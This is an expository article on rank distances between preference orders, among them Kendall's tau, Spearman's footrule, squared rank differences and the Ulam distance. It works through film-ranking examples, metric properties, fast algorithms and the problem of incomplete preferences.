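# Rank distances between preference orders and their limits for incomplete preferences

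## What does it mean for two people's preferences to be far apart?

A rank distance is a number that measures how far apart two people's preferences are. It compares two orderings of the same things, and is zero when the orderings match and grows as they diverge. Statisticians, economists, voting theorists and computer scientists use rank distances and have proposed many of them. The best known are Kendall's tau, Spearman's footrule and the Ulam distance.

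The things that people put in order are the *alternatives*: films, candidates, policies, job offers. A *ranking* places all of them in order from best to worst, with no two sharing a place. Three friends have each ranked the same five films, favourite first:

- Ana: a b c d e
- Ben: b c d e a
- Cleo: b a d c e

Ben agrees with Ana about the order of b, c, d and e, but puts her favourite film last. Cleo keeps every film within one place of where Ana has it, but swaps Ana's top two and her third and fourth. Who is closer to Ana?

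How far apart two people's preferences are may depend on how distance is measured. In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and Haddawy (2013) give an example in which three people rank three options for an evening out in Milwaukee. Xaviera likes the blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Yvette's order is basketball, pub, film. Zelda's is basketball, film, pub, the exact reverse of Xaviera's. Yvette and Zelda are equally far from Xaviera by Spearman's footrule, which adds up differences in position, but Yvette is closer by the share of pairs that two people order differently.

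### Kinds of order

Many people's preferences are less tidy than Ana's. A *ranking with ties* lets alternatives share a place. For example, *a* may come first, *b* and *c* share second place, and *d* and *e* follow in that order. Such a ranking is still complete in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), because for any two alternatives the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

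A *partial order* may leave some pairs uncompared. It only requires that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c, and that no chain of preferences leads back to its starting point. For example, someone may prefer b to d without comparing c to either. A ranking with ties cannot represent these preferences, because c would have to tie with both b and d, which would make b and d tie as well.

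A *completion*, which mathematicians call a "linear extension", is a full ranking, without ties, that respects every preference in a partial order. The person who prefers b to d has three completions over those three films, since c can go on top, in the middle or at the bottom. In an example from *Time Series Analysis of Rankings* (2025), the preferences "1 over 2" and "1 over 3" fit exactly two full rankings, 1 2 3 and 1 3 2. The number of completions grows quickly as more preferences are missing. Someone who states no preference among five films has 120 completions, which are all the possible rankings. Some computer scientists use "completion" more loosely. In *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (2010), Pini, Rossi and colleagues let a completion fill an unknown pair with a preference, a tie or a verdict of "incomparable".

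### Why anyone wants such a number

Finding people with similar tastes is the most familiar use of a distance between preferences. Because drawing out a person's full preferences takes a long time, Ha and Haddawy suggest asking a new user for a few preferences, finding the existing user whose preferences are closest, and using that user's preferences as a first guess. They tried this in an experimental film recommender called MovieFinder. The method depends on a sensible measure of how close two users' preferences are.

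Economists have other reasons to measure this distance. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, mention experimenters who want to know how much preferences vary among their subjects. They also mention comparison with a benchmark. For example, one can decide which of two people is more patient by measuring how far each person's preference is from a perfectly patient one. The same method can measure indecision, by the distance to a complete preference, or irrationality, by the distance to the preferences that satisfy some axiom.

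Rank distances can also help describe divisions within a group. Feigin and Alvo, in *Intergroup Diversity and Concordance for Ranking Data*, use them to build tests for comparing populations of rankers. Diaconis (1988), in *Metrics on Groups, and Their Statistical Uses*, notes that several hundred rankings of ten items are hard to grasp by eye. Given the distances between them, a scaling program can draw a map that places people with similar rankings close together.

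The measures are older than most of these uses. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a paper on the association between two things, which expanded on Francis Galton's idea of the correlation coefficient, according to the PMC Lab, a personality research group. The footrule followed in 1906. The bibliography of an early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, lists Karl Pearson's criticism of it from 1907 and Spearman's reply from 1910. Maurice Kendall introduced his coefficient, which uses pairs instead of positions, in 1938. The aim until then was mostly statistical, and *The null distributions of popular distance functions for rank vectors* (Marden, 2024) explains that many of the distances were originally meant as alternatives to ordinary correlation. John Kemeny (1959) applied Kendall's count to preferences as a way to choose a group's ranking. He and Laurie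 Snell gave axioms for it, which Nishimura and Ok take as the starting point of the literature on distances between preferences. In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham returned to the footrule and worked out how it relates to the other measures. *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group* (Hadjicostas and Monico) also credits them with introducing distances that don't depend on how the alternatives are labelled.

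### What a distance has to satisfy

Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a distance d that meets three conditions. For any rankings x, y and z:

1. d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only when x and y are identical.
2. d(x, y) = d(y, x), so Ana is as far from Ben as Ben is from Ana.
3. d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. This is the *triangle inequality*.

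The third condition is easy to break by accident. One reasonable-looking measure counts the pairs of neighbouring films in one person's list that the other person puts in the opposite order. This count can depend on whose list one starts from, so the measure adds the counts from both lists. The sum is symmetric, and it is zero only for identical lists. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2016), in *A central limit theorem for a new statistic on permutations*, tried this measure, and Graham showed them that it fails the third condition. Translated into films, their counterexample uses the rankings c d a b e and a d e b c. Each is at distance 2 from Ana's ranking, a b c d e, but their distance from each other is 6, which is more than the total of 4 for the route through Ana.

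How much the triangle inequality matters depends on the use. It isn't needed to compare whether Ben or Cleo is closer to Ana, and Chatterjee and Diaconis note that their sum can still be a useful measure of disarray without it. Diaconis had admitted in 1988 that he never found the inequality very useful once a distance had been turned into a correlation. It matters more when grouping people by taste, because without it two people who are both very close to Ana could be far from each other, and it would be unclear what the group had in common.

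Besides meeting the three conditions, a distance must not change when the alternatives are relabelled. Diaconis illustrates this with three students and two exams. Bob comes first in both. Bill is second in the midterm and third in the final, and Jane is the other way round. If the teacher lists the students as Bill, Bob, Jane, their places read 2 1 3 for the midterm and 3 1 2 for the final, and turning one row into the other takes three swaps of neighbouring numbers. If the teacher lists them as Bob, Bill, Jane, the rows read 1 2 3 and 1 3 2, and one swap is enough, although only the order of the columns has changed. Sorting the columns by one of the two rows before counting fixes this, giving one swap either way. In the words of Chatterjee and Diaconis, "common sense requires" this kind of invariance, and all the standard measures have it.

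The case for a distance that ignores which items are which isn't always compelling. Diaconis describes an experiment in which a subject ranks seven musical tones from high to low. If some tones are much closer in pitch than others, it may be natural to weight mistakes differently in different parts of the scale, and then the distance depends on which tones are misranked.

Some distances also ignore the labels on the places, so that exchanging first and second place counts the same as exchanging first and last. One is the Hamming distance, which counts the alternatives whose positions differ. Such distances suit a task like matching five people with five psychological profiles, where no profile ranks above another, but they suit preferences less well because second place is nearer to first than fifth place is. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024)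 therefore recommends the footrule and the distances of Kendall and Spearman for preference data.

### When a comparison is missing

Ana, Ben and Cleo each have an opinion on every pair of films. Real data often have gaps, and the same gap can arise in at least four ways.

The person may be *indifferent*, meaning they consider c and d equally good. A tie correctly records this settled opinion.

The person may also be *unable to compare* the two alternatives. Pini and colleagues give the examples of a biography and a novel, which people may judge by criteria too different to compare, and of a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one. More information does not always help. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a rule on which x counts as at least as good as y if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls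 short by two points or more on any one of them. If two alternatives score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the second does better on two criteria but falls two points short on the third, so it does not count as at least as good as the first. The first does better on only one criterion, so it does not count as at least as good as the second either, even though every score is known.

Indifference and incomparability look the same to an observer, since in both cases the person declines to pick. The small-improvement test is a standard way to tell them apart, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to fruit. A shopper who likes apples has no preference between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. If the shopper is indifferent, adding one apple to the first bundle should make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, the two original bundles were incomparable.

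A third possibility is that nobody asked. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) lists common ways this happens: ranks go missing at random, people rank only their top few, or researchers show each person only some of the items. The person may well have an order for the unranked items, or may not have formed one yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows which is best doesn't need to make up their mind about the other four.

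Finally, the person may *not know* one of the alternatives. In an example from *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, some judges know only alternatives 1 and 2, and others know only 2 and 4. Asking the first group about alternative 4 would be pointless until they had tried it.

These cases need different treatment because a completion means something different in each. If Ben has a view about c and d but nobody asked him, one completion of his stated preferences is his true ranking, and it makes sense to estimate how far that ranking is from Ana's. If he cannot compare c and d, none of the completions is his ranking, and choosing one means inventing an opinion for him. *Time Series Analysis of Rankings* describes a common statistical approach, which is to assume that a complete ranking exists behind the incomplete one. That assumption seems reasonable when a question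 was never asked, but it is much harder to defend when someone cannot compare the options, as with the biography and the novel.

The classical measures assume that none of the four cases occurs. In Marden's setup, every object gets exactly one rank, with no ties and no missing values, and both people rank the same objects.

This is a strong assumption, and Cailloux and Destercke argue that the evidence is against it as a description of people in general. They count a preference as genuine only if it stays the same over a short time and under irrelevant changes in how the question is asked, a test that many preferences fail. In one study they cite, subjects compared a full clean-up of a polluted beach, at $750,000 a year, with a partial one at $250,000. When 104 people chose between the two directly, 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the value that would make the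 two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. If researchers had questioned Ana by one method and Ben by the other, part of the distance between their preferences could come from the difference in method.

Cailloux and Destercke allow that assuming completeness may be justified when researchers narrow what they study, for example to choices alone and not judgments. Three friends who have all seen the same five films and answer the same question about them are probably close to such a case.

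## How do Kendall's tau and Spearman's measures count disagreement?

*A new measure of rank correlation* (Kendall, 1938) proposed a coefficient for two rankings of the same objects, such as Ana's and Ben's rankings of films. It compares the order of films in each pair, whereas Spearman's measures compare each film's place in the two rankings.

### Counting pairs

Five films make ten pairs. A pair is *discordant* if the two people order it differently, and the *Kendall distance* K is the number of discordant pairs. Ana and Ben disagree about a and b, a and c, a and d, and a and e, so K = 4. Ana and Cleo disagree only about a and b and about c and d, so K = 2.

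K is at most n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs among n alternatives, and it reaches this maximum only when one ranking is the reverse of the other. For five films, the maximum is 10. Some authors divide K by the maximum and report the share of discordant pairs. Both versions are called Kendall tau distance, as Cicirello (2019) points out in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, so the distance between Ana's and Ben's rankings may be 4 in one paper and 0.4 in another.

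### Swapping neighbours

K is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one list into the other. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) define it this way in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*.

The two definitions give the same number because swapping two neighbouring films changes the order of only that pair. Each swap therefore removes at most one discordant pair, so removing K of them takes at least K swaps.

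K swaps are also enough to turn Ben's list into Ana's. If the lists differ, Ben's contains two neighbours that Ana would put the other way round, because if she agreed with the order of every two neighbours, she would agree with the whole list. Swapping two such neighbours removes exactly one discordant pair, so none remain after K swaps.

Bubble sort, one of the simplest sorting methods, works like this. It runs down a list, swaps any neighbours that stand in the wrong order, and starts again from the top until there is nothing left to swap. On Ben's list it lifts film a by one place in each run:

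b c d e a → b c d a e → b c a d e → b a c d e → a b c d e

That makes four swaps. Cleo's list takes two, one for b and a and one for d and c.

Counting swaps also makes it easy to see that K satisfies the triangle inequality. One way to turn Ben's list into Ana's is to turn it into Cleo's first and then turn Cleo's into Ana's. The smallest number of swaps needed to get from Ben's list to Ana's therefore can't be more than the total needed when going through Cleo's.

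The Kendall distance is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one order into the other. If any two alternatives may change places, the smallest number of swaps is the Cayley distance. Farnoud and colleagues give the example of 1 2 3 4 and 1 4 3 2, which differ by a single swap of 2 and 4, so their Cayley distance is 1. The Kendall distance between these orders is 3, because the pairs 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are all discordant.

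The number of swaps also depends on which list one sorts. Cicirello compares the rankings 3 1 4 2 and 2 4 3 1, where the numbers are the names of items, best first. Five of the six pairs are discordant, and turning one ranking into the other takes at least five swaps of neighbours, so the Kendall distance is 5. One can also write each ranking as a row of places, giving the place of item 1, then of item 2, and so on. The rows are then 2 4 1 3 and 4 1 3 2, and three swaps of neighbours turn the first into the second, but this count is not the Kendall distance. Diaconis's example of the two exams showed the same problem.

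### Counting quickly

Checking every pair is easy with five films, but 1,000 films require 499,500 comparisons, and a million require about 500 billion. A music site that searches its whole database for users with similar tastes, as in a lecture example from the University of Washington, needs a faster method.

The faster method first renumbers each item by its position in the first list, counting from 0. In an example from Tralie's *The Kendall Tau Distance between Two Rankings, And Kemeny-Optimal Rank Aggregation*, the lists 0 4 3 1 2 and 1 4 2 3 0 become 0 1 2 3 4 and 3 1 4 2 0. Every discordant pair is then an *inversion* in the second list, meaning that a larger number comes before a smaller one.

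Merge sort then counts the inversions while it puts the list in order. It splits the list in two, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. On Tralie's list it goes as follows:

1. The left half, 3 1, has one inversion. Sorted, it reads 1 3.
2. The right half, 4 2 0, has three inversions, which the algorithm finds by splitting that half again. Sorted, it reads 0 2 4.
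3. In the merge, 0 goes first. It jumps ahead of both 1 and 3, which adds two inversions. Next comes 1, which adds none. Then 2 jumps ahead of 3 and adds one. The remaining numbers, 3 and 4, add none.

The total is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so seven of the ten pairs are discordant.

Sorting the halves before the merge doesn't change the number of inversions between them, because each number stays in the same half. Sorting also makes the method fast. If 0 is smaller than the front number of the sorted left half, it is also smaller than every number behind that one, so the algorithm can add all those inversions after a single comparison.

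Each round of merging handles every number about once, and building the full list from single items takes about log n rounds (using base 2). The total is about n log n steps, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 films. To reach this speed, the method has to count and sort together. Chakrabarty's *Divide and Conquer* first describes a version that does them separately, which needs about n(log n)² steps because it sorts the same stretches of the list repeatedly. Cicirello credits the faster method to a 1966 paper by Knight.

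### Adding up places

*Spearman's footrule*, F, ignores pairs. For each film, take the difference between its places in the two lists, drop the minus sign if there is one, and add up the results:

F = Σ |place in the first list − place in the second list|

Ana ranks film a first and Ben ranks it fifth, a difference of 4. Each of the other four films is one place higher in Ben's list than in Ana's, so F = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. Cleo ranks four films one place away from where Ana ranks them and puts e in the same place, so F = 4.

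The footrule is a metric. For each film, it measures the distance between the film's two places. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, and this remains true when the distances are added up over all the films. The footrule is also quick to compute, taking only one pass through the films. According to Sen (2011), its uses now include combining search results, genomics and litigation.

Both of Ana's footrule distances are even, as footrule distances between complete rankings always are. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, tell how the mathematician Noga Alon proved this at the age of twelve. Friends of his parents had come over during the Eurovision Song Contest, and each guest guessed the final ranking of the countries. A guest's score was the footrule distance between the guess and the result, and every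 score was even. Alon's mother thought the scores had to be even, but a guest who was an engineer insisted that they didn't. She suggested asking her son.

His argument starts with the signed differences between guessed and final places. Both rankings use each place from 1 to n once, so these differences add up to zero, which is even. Changing −k to k raises the total by 2k, so changing −3 to 3 raises it by 6. Each change is even, so the total is still even once all the minus signs are gone. In Ben's case, a moves down four places and the other films move up four places between them, for a total of 8.

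Ekhad and Zeilberger began to study this sum thinking it was new. When they wrote to Persi Diaconis about it, he replied that statisticians call it Spearman's footrule.

The largest possible footrule distance F is n²/2 when n is even and (n² − 1)/2 when n is odd. Daly and Vojtěchovský (2015), in *How permutations displace points and stretch intervals*, prove this with a picture. On a line marked with the places 1 to n, each film has a segment running from its place in one list to its place in the other. If the segments of two films don't touch, swapping those films in the second list increases F by twice the gap between the segments. F is therefore largest only if every two segments touch or overlap.

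For an even number of films, F is largest when every film in the top half of one list is in the bottom half of the other. F is then twice the amount by which the sum of the bottom-half places exceeds the sum of the top-half places. For four films that is 2 × ((3 + 4) − (1 + 2)) = 8, or 4²/2. For an odd number of films, the middle place needs separate treatment, and the maximum for five films is 12.

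A complete reversal reaches the maximum footrule distance, but so do many other rankings. Someone who ranks the films d e c a b is at the maximum distance of 12 from Ana, yet still agrees with her that a is better than b and d better than e. Their Kendall distance is 8 out of a possible 10. Of the 120 possible rankings of five films, 20 are at the maximum footrule distance from Ana's. With ten films the number is 14,400. Two people at the maximum footrule distance therefore don't necessarily have opposite tastes, as they would at the maximum Kendall distance.

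### Squaring the differences

Spearman's other measure, Σd², squares each alternative's difference in place, d, and adds the squares. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) treats this sum and the footrule as the two popular ways to measure the error between rankings. Σd² is 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20 for Ana and Ben, and 4 for Ana and Cleo.

Squaring gives more weight to large differences. Film a accounts for half of the footrule distance between Ana and Ben, but for four fifths of Σd². The maximum of Σd² is n(n² − 1)/3, which only a complete reversal reaches. For five films, a complete reversal gives differences of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 40.

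Σd² is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Ana's ranking can be turned into Ben's by moving film a down one place at a time, in four steps. Each step moves two films by one place, so its Σd² is 2, and the four steps total 8. Comparing the two rankings directly gives 20. When the top film in a list of n moves to the bottom this way, the direct figure is n/2 times the total for the steps, so the violation grows without limit as lists get longer. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) note in *Comparing Top k Lists* that Σd² isn't even a "near metric", a measure for which the direct distance is at most some fixed multiple of the total along any route.

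Taking the square root of Σd² fixes this. A ranking of five films gives five places, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. The square root is then the straight-line distance between two such points, which is never longer than a route through other points. From Ana to Ben it is about 4.5, while the four steps add up to about 5.7. Fagin and colleagues call this square root "Spearman's rho", although most statisticians use that name for a correlation coefficient based on the same squares.

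### What counts as one unit

| Measure | One unit of disagreement | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Ben and Cleo | Maximum for five films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | one pair in opposite order | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| F | one film, one place away | 8 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Σd² | depends on how far the film has already moved | 20 | 4 | 14 | 40 |

By all three measures, Cleo is closer to Ana than Ben is. But the Kendall distance puts Ben equally far from Ana and Cleo, while the other two measures put him closer to Cleo.

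K counts the pairs of films that two people order differently, which equals the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring films needed to turn one order into the other. Ana and Ben's four discordant pairs all involve the same film, but K would be the same if they were spread over the list. F adds up how many places each film is from its position in the other person's order. If two orders differ only by one swap of neighbours, the smallest possible disagreement, F is 2 because two films each move one place.

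Each extra place a film moves adds more to Σd² than the one before. The first adds 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. The last step of film a's fall to the bottom of Ben's list therefore adds more to Σd² than the moves of the other four films combined. Whether this weighting is appropriate depends on what the rankings are for. If Ana and Ben are choosing a film to watch together, a film that one loves and the other puts last may well matter more than several films that are one place apart. If the places mostly reflect near-ties, squaring may give too much weight to one unusual opinion.

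### From distance to correlation

A rank correlation puts a distance on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The conversion is 1 − 2 × (distance ÷ maximum distance). Putting in K and its maximum, n(n − 1)/2, gives *Kendall's tau*:

tau = 1 − 4K / (n(n − 1))

Putting in Σd² and its maximum, n(n² − 1)/3, gives *Spearman's rho*:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For Ana and Ben, tau = 1 − 16/20 = 0.2 and rho = 1 − 120/120 = 0. For Ana and Cleo, tau = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6 and rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

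Tau is also the number of pairs that two people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ana and Ben agree on six pairs and disagree on four, so their tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. This means tau is the chance that two people agree about a randomly chosen pair of films minus the chance that they disagree. With a tau of 0.2, Ana and Ben agree on 60% of pairs, not 20%.

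Rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, applied to places. Subtracting the average place, 3, from each place turns Ana's numbers for films a to e into −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and Ben's into 2, −2, −1, 0, 1. Multiplying the two numbers for each film and adding the products gives −4 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 0. Dividing this by 10, the sum of squares of either list, gives a rho of 0. For Cleo the products add up to 8, so rho is 0.8.

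The same steps work for any n. Let V be the sum of squares of either list after subtracting its average, and let P be the sum of the products of the paired entries in the two centered lists. Expanding the squared differences gives Σd² = 2V − 2P, so the correlation P/V equals 1 − Σd²/(2V). Substituting V = n(n² − 1)/12 gives the formula for rho.

Two rankings with a rho of 0 can still partly agree. Ana and Ben rank b, c, d and e in the same order, but film a is so much lower in Ben's ranking than in Ana's that its product cancels the others in the sum.

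Converting the footrule to this scale in the same way gives −1/3 for Ana and Ben and 1/3 for Ana and Cleo. With the footrule, though, −1 doesn't necessarily mean that the rankings are reversed, since 20 different rankings would score −1 against Ana's.

### What a correlation gains and loses

Without context, a correlation is easier to interpret than a distance. Szufa (2024) notes in *Map of Elections* that knowing two elections are at distance five doesn't tell us whether five is a lot. The same is true of distances between two people's rankings. A Kendall distance of 4 is sizeable for five films, where tau is 0.2, but tiny for 100 films, where tau is 0.998. A negative tau also shows that two people disagree on more pairs than they agree on. Kendall's paper gives the values of tau that come from comparing one ranking with all possible rankings, which helps in judging whether an observed agreement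 could be due to chance.

A correlation is no longer a distance, because identical rankings get 1 instead of 0 and some values are negative. Fagin and colleagues prefer a scale from 0 to 1 because they want to study whether their measures are metrics, and a measure scaled from −1 to 1 cannot be one.

Subtracting tau from 1 gives a distance, because 1 − tau is just K times a constant. However, 1 − rho is a multiple of Σd², so it violates the triangle inequality. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, show that the square root of (1 − rho)/2 is a metric. This distance is about 0.71 between Ana and Ben and 0.32 between Ana and Cleo.

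Taking the square root of 1 − rho never changes who is closest to Ana, but it matters for some search and grouping algorithms. As van Dongen and Enright explain, these algorithms use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons, and because 1 − rho can violate that inequality, they could skip a comparison they needed.

A correlation also depends on the number of alternatives, even when the disagreement stays the same. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank a sixth film last. They still disagree about the same four pairs, so K is still 4, and F and Σd² don't change either. But tau rises from 0.2 to 0.47, and rho from 0 to 0.43. A researcher could make almost any two people look similar by adding enough films that both rank at the bottom in the same order. Reporting the number of alternatives, n, along with tau guards against this because readers can then calculate K as n(n − 1)(1 − tau)/4.

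## What does the Ulam distance count instead?

By the Kendall distance, the footrule and Σd², Cleo's taste in films is closer to Ana's than Ben's is. But Ben's list differs from Ana's only in that film a is last instead of first. Without that film, the two lists are identical. Making Ana's and Cleo's lists identical requires removing two films, one of a and b, and one of c and d.

The *Ulam distance* U is the smallest number of alternatives one has to delete from both rankings to leave the same list, which is how *Diametric problem for permutations with the Ulam metric (optimal anticodes)* (2024) defines it. The usual definition starts from the alternatives that stay. A *common subsequence* is a series of alternatives that both people put in the same order, whether or not other alternatives stand between them. Then:

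U = n − length of the longest common subsequence

The longest common subsequence of Ana's and Ben's lists is b c d e, so U = 5 − 4 = 1. Ana's and Cleo's lists share no more than three films in the same order, for example a c e, so U = 2. Ben is therefore closer to Ana than Cleo is under the Ulam distance, while the other measures put Cleo closer.

According to *Metrics on Permutations, a Survey* (Deza and Huang, 1997), the mathematician Stanisław Ulam and his colleagues introduced the Ulam distance for research on DNA, and Vladimir Levenshtein used it for codes that correct transmission errors.

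### Taking out and reinserting

U is also the smallest number of moves needed to turn one ranking into the other, where each move takes out one alternative and puts it back anywhere in the list. *Metrics on Groups, and Their Statistical Uses* gives the example of sorting a shelf of books by pulling out one book at a time and inserting it elsewhere. Ben's list needs one move, which takes film a from the bottom to the top.

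Farnoud, Skachek and Milenkovic (2012), in *Error-Correction in Flash Memories via Codes in the Ulam Metric*, prove in two steps that the definitions agree. First, they show that the number of moves needed is at most n minus the length of the longest common subsequence. The films in that subsequence are already in the right order, so they can stay put while each of the others moves once into place.

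Second, fewer moves are never enough, because one move can lengthen the longest common subsequence by at most one film. If we take the longest common subsequence after a move and leave out the film that moved, the remaining films were in the same order in both lists before the move too. The lists therefore already had a common subsequence at most one film shorter. Once the lists are identical, their longest common subsequence has length n, so the number of moves must be at least n minus the length of the original longest common subsequence.

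U is a metric because every move can be undone and the triangle inequality holds for the same reason as with swaps of neighbours. Since each move is one deletion and one insertion, U is half the number of deletions and insertions needed to turn one list into the other. *Hardness of Approximation of Rank Aggregation on Ulam Metric* (2026) cites this link to the "edit distances" used to compare texts and DNA sequences as one of the main reasons for interest in the measure.

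The maximum of U is n − 1, because any single film is a common subsequence of length one. Two rankings reach this maximum only if no pair of films is in the same order in both, so one ranking is the reverse of the other. For five films the maximum is 4, so U has only five possible values. Of the 120 possible rankings, 16 are at distance 1 from Ana's, 61 at distance 2 and 41 at distance 3. Cleo's ranking is at distance 2, as are about half of all possible rankings.

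### Finding the longest common subsequence with a card game

Eight films give 255 non-empty sets that might form the longest common subsequence, and the number roughly doubles with each extra film. A card game called *patience sorting* finds the longest one without checking every set.

Suppose one person ranks eight films a b c d e f g h and another ranks them d a f b e h g c. The first step, as in the fast method for counting discordant pairs, is to number the films from 1 to 8 in the first person's order, which turns the second list into 4 1 6 2 5 8 7 3. Films that both people put in the same order now appear as numbers that increase from left to right, so the task is to find the *longest increasing subsequence* of this one list.

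The player then deals the numbers as cards, from left to right. Each card goes on the leftmost pile whose top card is higher. If there is no such pile, the card starts a new one on the right.

| Card | Where it goes | Top cards afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | starts the first pile | 4 |
| 1 | on the 4 | 1 |
| 6 | starts a second pile | 1 6 |
| 2 | on the 6 | 1 2 |
| 5 | starts a third pile | 1 2 5 |
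| 8 | starts a fourth pile | 1 2 5 8 |
| 7 | on the 8 | 1 2 5 7 |
| 3 | on the 5 | 1 2 3 7 |

There are four piles, so the longest increasing subsequence has four cards and U = 8 − 4 = 4.

The number of piles can't be smaller than the length of the longest increasing subsequence. Within a pile, every later card is lower than the ones beneath it, so an increasing subsequence can use at most one card from each pile. To find a subsequence that does use one from each, the player notes which card is on top of the pile to the left whenever a card goes on any pile but the first. That card came earlier and is lower, since otherwise the new card would have gone on top of it. As *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) explains, following these notes back from the last pile recovers a longest increasing subsequence. When the 7 arrived, the 5 was on top of the third pile. The 2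 was on top of the second when the 5 arrived, and the 1 was on top of the first when the 2 arrived, so the subsequence is 1 2 5 7, or films a, b, e and g. The final top cards, 1 2 3 7, are not an increasing subsequence, because the 3 came after the 7.

The game is quick because the top cards always increase from left to right, so a computer can find the right pile by checking the middle one, discarding half of the piles, and repeating. That takes about log n comparisons per card, or n log n in total, about the same as counting discordant pairs with merge sort. This is the best possible for arbitrary numbers, but ranks are the whole numbers from 1 to n, and *Log-concavity, the Ulam distance and involutions* (2015) cites a method for them that takes about n log(log n) steps. Bespamyatnikh and Segal (2000) credit the game to Colin Mallows, who proposed it as a way to sort cards by hand, and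 the n log n algorithm to Donald Knuth.

Finding a ranking for a whole group is much harder. One natural choice is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the members' own rankings. Under the Kendall distance, a computer can approximate this ranking as closely as desired in reasonable time. Under the Ulam distance, even approximating it is hard with only four people, as *Ulam Rank Aggregation Is Hard to Approximate for Four Rankings* (2026) shows.

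### When a single move is the right unit

Farnoud, Skachek and Milenkovic wanted to correct errors in flash memory that stores information as a ranking of cells by electric charge. If the cell ranked second leaks and drops to eighth place, the Kendall distance is 6. But only one cell leaked, and Farnoud and colleagues argue that this should count as one error.

The same argument can apply to preferences. Perhaps Ben fell asleep during film a, or mixed it up with another film of the same name. His list then contains one mistake, and a distance of 1 describes it better than a distance of 4. The Ulam distance is a sensible choice when people probably agree on most of the order but a few alternatives are badly out of place, for example because of a data entry error or a personal grudge against one candidate.

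The Ulam distance misleads when the size of a move matters. If Ben had only swapped Ana's last two films, his Ulam distance from her would also be 1. In a list of 100 films, moving the favourite to the bottom counts as one move, and so does swapping the films in 99th and 100th place, although the first change reverses 99 pairs and the second only one. U is never larger than K, but K can be up to n − 1 times as large. Farnoud and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their field, where small drops in charge are more common than large ones, and leave a version with limited moves to a companion paper. Small changes of mind may well be more common than large ones too.

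The choice of distance also depends on what it is for. The Kendall distance measures how often Ana and Ben will disagree when they choose between two films, whereas the Ulam distance is closer to a count of the separate causes of their disagreements.

Even as a count of causes, U works only if each cause affects one alternative. Suppose someone ranks five comedies above five thrillers, and a friend keeps the order within each genre but puts the thrillers first. They disagree only about which genre comes first, yet U is 5 out of a possible 9, because five films have to move. U also doesn't always identify which films are out of place. Between Ana and Ben, the film out of place has to be a, but between Ana and Cleo there are four equally good answers.

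### Two unrelated rankings

In 1961 Ulam asked for the average length of the longest increasing subsequence in a randomly shuffled list. The answer also gives the typical Ulam distance between two unrelated rankings.

A short calculation shows why the length grows no faster than √n. Two unrelated rankings put any given k films in the same order with probability 1/k!, because all k! orders are equally likely. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose the k films, which is at most nᵏ/k!. The expected number of common subsequences of length k is therefore at most nᵏ/(k!)². Since k! is larger than (k/e)ᵏ, this bound is less than (e√n/k)²ᵏ. That shrinks rapidly once k exceeds e√n, or about 2.72√n, so much longer common subsequences are very unlikely.

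The true figure is about 2√n. *On Longest Increasing Subsequences and Random Young Tableaux* (Wellner, 2002) recounts how mathematicians found it. Baer and Brock's computer experiments suggested 2√n in 1968, and John Hammersley proved in 1972 that the length divided by √n converges to a constant between π/2 and e. In 1977, Logan and Shepp showed that the constant is at least 2, and Vershik and Kerov showed that it is exactly 2.

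U for unrelated rankings is thus about n − 2√n. As a share of the maximum, n − 1, it approaches 1 as the lists get longer. Wellner also simulated 10,000 random lists of each of many lengths, and his averages give these figures:

| Alternatives | Longest common subsequence | U | U ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 58.2 | 941.8 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 192.3 | 9,807.7 | 0.98 |

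For short lists, 2√n is noticeably too high. *Universality for mathematical and physical systems* gives a more accurate average, 2√n − 1.77n^(1/6), which follows from a theorem that Baik, Deift and Johansson proved in 1999.

U is therefore hard to interpret as a share of its maximum. The average Kendall distance between unrelated rankings is half the maximum at every length, so a tau near 0 always means "unrelated". Converting U to a correlation in the same way would give unrelated rankings of 1,000 films a score of about −0.89, close to the −1 of opposite rankings. It makes more sense to compare U with n − 2√n, or with simulated values for short lists, than with n − 1.

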